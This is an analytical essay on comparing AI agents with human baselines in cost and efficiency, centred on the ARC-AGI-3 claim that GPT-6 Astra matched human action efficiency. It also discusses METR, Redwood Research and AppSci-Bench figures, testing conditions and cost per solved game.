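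Some of the growth in time horizons might come from higher spending. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of agents whose task length and costs both triple each year, so their cost relative to people stays the same. If costs grow faster than task length, agents become less competitive even as their horizons lengthen. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that total costs can rise because agents do larger tasks or because they spend more on a task of the same size, and that only the second makes agents more expensive relative to people.

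Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found little sign in METR's data that higher spending explained the growth in time horizons. Successful runs on tasks at a model's 50% horizon cost about 3% as much as paying a person to do the same tasks, and this percentage hadn't risen from one leading model to the next. Capping the agents' spending barely slowed the growth in time horizons.

The 3% covers only successful runs, though. At a 50% success rate, an agent needs two attempts per success on average, so the cost rises to about 6% if failed runs cost as much as successful ones. For a task that takes an expert one hour, two attempts would cost about $8.60. If checking each attempt took 3.5 minutes, as it did for METR's maintainers, that would add $16.80. The total of $25.40, most of it for checking, is about 18% of the human cost.

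The choice of people affects costs as much as time horizons. The repair that took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 would cost $12 or $194 at the same hourly rate. An agent that did it for $20 would be much cheaper than the contractor but more expensive than the maintainer.

METR has also compared costs on the NanoGPT speedrun, a problem where people have made steady progress and the goal is to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods suggested that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs around $2,500. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026. They had up to $10,000 to spend, enough to pay people for gains of about 4%, but made only small contributions.

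METR calls the cost of the human work very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. Counting only the hours behind successful ideas would make people look much cheaper, just as Redwood's 3% figure makes agents look cheaper by leaving out failed runs.

### When people can use AI

AppSci-Bench, published in November 2026, tries to match the conditions more closely. It tests how well an AI model can build an agent for a business, for example to check invoices or serve airline customers. The builder has to question a simulated client, because the client reveals details only when asked. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, had two people attempt each of seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours. The AI builder had up to three hours, along with limits on its number of turns. Both sides could question the client and use the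 same development environment, and the same tests determined their scores:

| Agent to be built | Two people's scores | People's average | AI builder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Call summaries | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
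| Customer database | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bank service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

People did better on four tasks and the AI builder did better on three, but the gap between the two people's results was often larger than the gap between their average and the AI builder's. The AI builder's averages also exclude builds that didn't work.

The people could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. The AI builder was the same model working alone in the researchers' own harness, so the study compares Opus 4.8 alone with people who were using it. Srivastava and colleagues present the study as a response to the lack of non-AI baselines, but it doesn't show how well people would do without AI.

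The comparison might instead show what a person adds to the model. People found out 83% of the client's requirements, while Opus 4.8 alone found out 59%, so people may help partly by asking better questions. But people also had more time and a different harness. The harness may matter, since the newer Opus 5 scored 59.1% on the main benchmark in Claude Code and 44.7% in the researchers' harness with similar instructions. A closer comparison would test people using Claude Code against Opus 4.8 working alone in Claude Code for the same time.

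A "human baseline" can mean people working alone or people working with AI. The people tested on RE-Bench and PaperBench could use AI tools, whereas METR excluded attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools on most of its other long tasks. A baseline from people with AI also goes out of date as the tools improve, so readers need to know which assistant people used and when. People who used an assistant from 2024 would probably score higher with a current one, even if their own skills hadn't changed.

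AppSci-Bench and PaperBench also score repeated attempts differently. AppSci-Bench's main score for AI builders takes the lowest result from three builds on each test question, to reward reliability, but its comparison with people uses averages. PaperBench used the best of three human attempts. Scoring one side on its best attempt and the other on its average or worst can create a large gap between equally able test takers.

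### Efficiency with more than one resource

Srivastava and colleagues plot the AI builders' scores against both dollars and minutes, but leave people off the charts. Suppose a person and two agents all complete a task to the same standard, with the cost of failed attempts and checking included:

| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 hours | $600 |
| Agent A | 1 hour | $20 |
| Agent B | 10 hours | $20 |

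Agent A is more efficient than the person, however much an hour is worth, because it uses less time and less money for the same result. Agent B saves $580 but takes six hours longer, so it's the better choice only if each extra hour of waiting costs less than about $97. A company whose website is down might pay far more than that to avoid each hour of delay, while someone who doesn't need the result until next week might pay nothing.

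This exchange rate between time and money depends on who needs the work and why, so the test results can't determine it. Counting more resources, such as electricity or a reviewer's attention, makes it less likely that one side will use less of everything. These studies also leave out what each side needed before the test, such as the model's training or the expert's years of education, and including it may change the comparison.

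If an agent finishes an ARC-AGI-3 game in fewer actions than a person but costs more to run, calling it more efficient overall requires deciding how much money each saved action is worth.

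## Testing the claim that an agent matched human efficiency

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It concluded that Astra had matched and surpassed people by ARC-AGI-3's measure of action efficiency. OpenAI made the same claim in its launch announcement by quoting ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who described the 96% result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

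Kamradt's quotation doesn't mention the harness or the effort setting. The announcement also gives Astra's best score, 99.9%, but that came from a different run, which used high effort. The run that produced the 96.0% figure scored 98.6%.

### Which levels the figures cover

ARC Prize doesn't say next to these figures which games they cover. It can't be just the full public set, which has 183 levels, because 175 levels would be 95.6% and 176 would be 96.2%, not the reported 96.0%. The figures probably cover the semi-private games, alone or together with the public ones.

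It's also unclear whether the 96.0% figure includes levels that Astra didn't finish. ARC Prize writes "96.0% of levels", but its chart of action counts shows only levels that Astra completed, and R&D World reported the figure as a share of completed levels.

Leaving out unfinished levels makes little difference for this run. A score of 98.6% on 55 games is 0.77 games short of a perfect score (1.4% of 55). Unfinished levels are always the last ones in a game, and those carry the most weight in the score. If the semi-private games have six to ten levels each, like the public ones, Astra can have left at most five levels unfinished, out of at least 330. Counting those five against Astra would lower the 96.0% to about 94.5%.

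Leaving unfinished levels out of an efficiency figure would matter much more in the Standard harness than in the Provider Adapter harness. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, examined Astra's published maximum-effort replays of the public games. Astra finished all 183 levels in the Provider Adapter harness but only 137 in the Standard harness, so a Standard figure based on finished levels would omit a quarter of the levels, probably including many of the hardest.

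The 51.7% depends on how ARC Prize calculated the average. Suppose an agent takes 2 actions on a level with a baseline of 10, and 180 on a level with a baseline of 200. It uses 80% fewer actions on the first level and 10% fewer on the second, an average of 45%. But its total of 182 actions is only 13% below the baseline total of 210. ARC Prize's wording suggests that it averaged over levels. Han and colleagues compared totals when they reported that Claude Opus 5, in their VISTA harness, used 57.4% fewer actions than people on the public games. Because the two percentages may have been calculated differently, they don't show which agent was more efficient.

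### The case for the claim

An action count measures how much a player has to interact with a game to beat it, including both the actions used to learn the rules and those used to carry out a solution. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that it also measures risk, since in many real situations every action can waste energy, lose progress or end in disaster. Thinking for longer has no such effect on the surroundings.

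Random guessing can't explain Astra's low counts. ARC Prize aimed to admit only levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries. It didn't always succeed, and random play solves the first level of one public game about once in 355 tries. But random play would almost never complete a whole game.

The games were also new, or nearly new, to both the people and the agents. The human testers had never seen them, and ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games unpublished, though some leakage is possible. To make sure that experience of one game wouldn't carry over to another, the developers checked for pairs that were too similar, meaning that a single program could solve both games with less than half the code of two separate programs.

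The baseline is also a demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. When models were scoring below 1%, momom2 criticised ARC-AGI-3 for choosing human figures that make people look good. That criticism now supports the claim about Astra. According to ARC Prize's summary, Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human", but the median covers only people who completed the level.

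Astra also went well beyond parity by beating the baseline on 96% of levels. If three people finish a level, only one of them can use fewer actions than the median. If ten finish, five can, because the baseline is then the sixth-best result. A typical finisher would therefore beat the baseline on a third to a half of levels, and Astra beat it at least about twice as often.

The result doesn't show that Astra beat the best people, though. ARC Prize also records the fewest actions any first-time player needed on each level, but its September post compares Astra only with the median.

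Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that an AI system might learn to finish games but would still need many more actions than a person. It now says that frontier models tend to either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

### How the testing conditions differed

The people and Astra played under different conditions, and most of the differences that clearly help one side help Astra:

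| Condition | People | Astra | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking between actions | Free, but uses up limited time | Free, and can be very long | Astra |
| Earlier reasoning | Ordinary memory | Retained reasoning and compaction | Neither clearly |
| Notes | No scratch pad | Written notes | Astra |
| Display | Coloured picture | Grid as text | Unknown |
| Time limit | Prompt to stop at 20 minutes, cutoff at 30 | Neither applied | Mostly Astra |
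| Games per session | About nine in 90 minutes | Each game separately | Unknown |
| Action limit | None | Five times the human baseline on each level | People, but hardly at all |
| Runs | One attempt per game | Six effort settings | Astra, slightly |

The uncounted thinking is probably the most important difference. Astra's run cost about $315 per game. At OpenAI's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, that would buy at most 6.3 million tokens of reasoning and replies, and the real number is lower because part of the money went on input. Even so, Astra could work through far more possible moves than a person could in 7.4 minutes, the length of the median attempt.

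The people and the agent also had reason to save different resources. People were short of time, and trying something is often quicker than working it out. For Astra, every action requires another call to the model, so thinking first can reduce the number of calls. A person who makes 40 quick moves and an agent that makes 20 after long reasoning may both be playing sensibly under their own conditions.

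Retained reasoning is easier to defend, because people also remember what they were thinking. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter harness on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses, so retained reasoning didn't raise its score by making it compute more.

Notes give Astra a clearer advantage. In one game, it wrote down the lengths of several moving parts and the exact order in which to extend and retract them. In another, it recorded the turn count, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. The human testers had to remember such details or work them out again, and each mistake could add to the number of actions they took.

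The display could matter a great deal, but nobody has measured its effect on people. Text gives an agent exact coordinates, while a picture lets a person see shapes and movement at a glance. Han and colleagues redrew the public games in 3D for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although only the graphics changed, its score fell from 99.0% to 84.1% and it needed many more actions. Its total of 20,640 actions was 20% above the sum of the human baselines, though this comparison is rough because the total probably includes actions on levels Sol didn't finish. Still, the experiment shows that an action count measures how well a player copes with the display as well as how well it learns.

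The time limit discouraged people from planning, which probably raised their action counts and made Astra look more efficient by comparison. It also stopped some slow players before they finished, which kept their high counts out of the baseline and made people look more efficient. This second effect is probably small, because most people who failed had stopped long before the cutoff.

Playing several games in a row may have tired people or made them hurry, but it also gave them practice. By the fourth or fifth game, they would have known that the first level teaches the controls and that later levels add new rules. Astra started each game without this recent practice, although its training may have included similar games.

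People could also restart a level, and some did so after finding the solution, to solve it more efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't say whether the actions before a restart count towards the baseline. If they don't, the baseline is lower on those levels and harder for Astra to beat.

The other two differences have little effect on this result. Astra usually needed about half as many actions as the baseline, far below the limit, and it scored about equally well at all six effort settings. The choice of setting may matter more for the action counts, but ARC Prize compared those with people's only at maximum effort.

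### Astra with code

The 96.0% doesn't include Astra's games in PRO-LONG, the harness that let it run its own code. ARC Prize's post describes the programs Astra wrote there but gives no score. Astra wrote route-finders, planners and programs to read the board. In the maze game tu93, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. In longer runs, it built small software libraries for a single game.

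Code changes what an action count measures, because an agent can try out moves in a program without using any actions. Once the program imitates the game correctly, the agent can test thousands of sequences of moves and then play only the shortest one it finds. It still has to use actions to discover the rules, but it can carry out the solution almost perfectly. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished it without a code interpreter. A fair comparison with PRO-LONG would need people who could write programs too.

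PRO-LONG and the Provider Adapter harness differ less than this suggests, because a model that reasons at length can also test sequences of moves in its private reasoning, though more slowly and with more mistakes. If it's unfair to compare people with an agent that uses a program to search, it's also somewhat unfair to compare them with one that searches in its private reasoning at $315 a game.

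### What a finished game costs

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the relationship between cost per task and performance as a key measure of efficiency. By that measure, Astra was less efficient than people.

Its run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 semi-private games, or about $315 each. Since Astra finished nearly all of them, a finished game cost about the same. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they solved. If 42% of attempts succeed, as on the public games, a solved game costs

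$12.78 ÷ 0.42 + $5 ≈ $35

so Astra cost about nine times as much.

The human cost per solved game could be higher. Some testers received $140, and the study's totals work out at about six attempts per person rather than nine. With those numbers, a game solved by a person costs about $60, and one solved by Astra costs about five times as much. People may also do worse on the semi-private games, but at $12.78 per attempt, their success rate would have to fall to about 4% before a solved game cost as much as Astra's.

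These prices measure different things. The testers' pay, which works out at about $77 an hour, compensates them for their time and for travelling to a testing centre in San Francisco. They might have played for much less at home. The figure leaves out the cost of recruiting them and running the centre. In a different labour market, the human cost would differ even if everyone played the same way.

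ARC Prize also estimates the cost of the energy that a player's brain uses. At 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per attempt. Astra's $315 is about 470,000 times that per-attempt cost, but this compares the cost of electricity with a retail price that also covers OpenAI's chips, buildings and staff. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the price goes to electricity, but if it were 1%, Astra's electricity would cost about 4,700 times as much as the brain's.

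Retail token prices can also change while the model's play stays the same. OpenAI offers a fast mode at twice the standard price, at which the same run would cost about $630 per game. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra in November. If the same cut applied to all the tokens in the September run, a game would cost about $252.

The size of the cost gap depends on the question being asked. A company choosing between hiring testers and buying tokens should compare the testers' pay with the retail price of the tokens. A researcher asking how much energy learning takes needs Astra's electricity use, which OpenAI hasn't published. People were cheaper in September under either reasonable set of market prices, but a large enough cut in token prices could reverse that even if Astra didn't become a better learner.

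### Do people and agents spend actions on the same things?

Two players can use the same number of actions for different purposes. To find out what people's actions are for, Liu and colleagues paid volunteers recruited online to play the public games while thinking aloud. Their October 2026 study contains 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people, with 136,876 actions matched to speech, and 250 published playthroughs by agents. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the purpose of each stretch of play, and one researcher checked 30 of the labels and agreed with them all.

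The main comparison uses 119 successful playthroughs by agents in three purpose-built harnesses, VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World:

| Purpose of the actions | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| Gathering information | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Both | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| None of these | 15.3% | 0.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the last row. Among actions with one of the three purposes, 56% of people's actions were for goals, 11% for information and 34% for both, compared with 57%, 12% and 31% for the agents. At this level of detail, people and agents divided these actions in almost the same way.

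Liu and colleagues found a larger difference in how players explored. When people acted to gain information, 40.6% of their actions were attempts to see what would happen, with no specific idea in mind, compared with 10.7% for agents. In both groups, about 49% of these actions tested a specific idea. But 35.5% of the agents' actions combined several kinds of exploration, compared with 0.1% of people's. If all those mixed actions included some exploration without a specific idea, the agents' share would rise to about 46%. The labels therefore don't show that people explore this way more often than agents do.

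People and agents also had about the same number of failed attempts per playthrough. People made 1,002 unsuccessful attempts to reach a goal, or 7.0 per playthrough, and agents made 822, or 6.9. People made 136 slips, such as clicking just outside a button, while agents made 7, but slips explain little of the gap in action counts because people took about a thousand actions for every slip.

The agents seemed to need fewer actions than people, both to learn and to carry out solutions. After a game's rule first took effect, people took 91 actions on average to show that they had understood it, and agents took 24. After understanding all the new rules on a level, people took another 95 actions to finish it, and agents took 49. These averages leave out many cases where nobody could tell when the player understood. Also, people who understand a rule without mentioning it look slower than an agent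 that writes everything down.

We can learn less about Astra from the study because its private reasoning isn't public. The researchers could find evidence that Astra had recognised a given rule for only 41% of the main rules in the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 78% in the Standard harness, where it finished far fewer games. Only one of Astra's 183 levels had enough evidence for the analysis of planning.

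The action records are more useful because they don't depend on what Astra wrote. When a rule first took effect, it did so within the first five actions of a level 56% of the time for Astra and 34% of the time for people. Astra also finished every public game, although about 10% of the main rules never took effect in its playthroughs, compared with fewer than 2% for people on the levels they reached. The researchers used the same software to detect the rules in both groups, so Astra may have found routes that avoided some of them. Those routes would save actions, but Astra would sometimes have learned less about a game than people did.

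The volunteers played under different conditions from ARC Prize's testers. The volunteers had up to an hour per game, and Liu and colleagues told them that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. Their playthroughs averaged 950 actions, while the official baselines average 685 per game. Part of the gap arises because the study includes some games more often than others and a few very long playthroughs can raise an average. Even so, it is risky to assume that people would take the same number of actions in a game whatever their instructions.

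### The version of the claim that stands

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with retained reasoning and compaction finished nearly every level, and usually needed fewer actions than the median first-time player who finished the same level. Unfinished levels, the choice of effort setting and ordinary luck can't explain a result this large, and the result doesn't depend on running code in the harness. It supports the claim that Astra matched people in action efficiency under ARC Prize's conditions.

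The result doesn't support the broader claim that Astra learns as efficiently as people in general. Astra had notes and far more room to think, and it cost five to nine times as much per solved game. In the Standard harness, it finished only 12 of the 25 public games. The result also doesn't cover messier tasks, which ARC Prize itself says these games don't represent, since every game has fixed rules and a definite goal.

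Later models have made the score less useful for testing such claims. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Because the score is capped at 100%, comparing these models with people now requires their action counts on each level.

Researchers could test a new group of human players to measure how much of Astra's lead comes from its testing conditions. They could randomly give half of the players paper, unlimited time and a bonus for using few actions, and test the other half under the original conditions. Astra used about half as many actions as the baseline, so its lead would disappear if the players given paper, time and a bonus also used half as many as the baseline.
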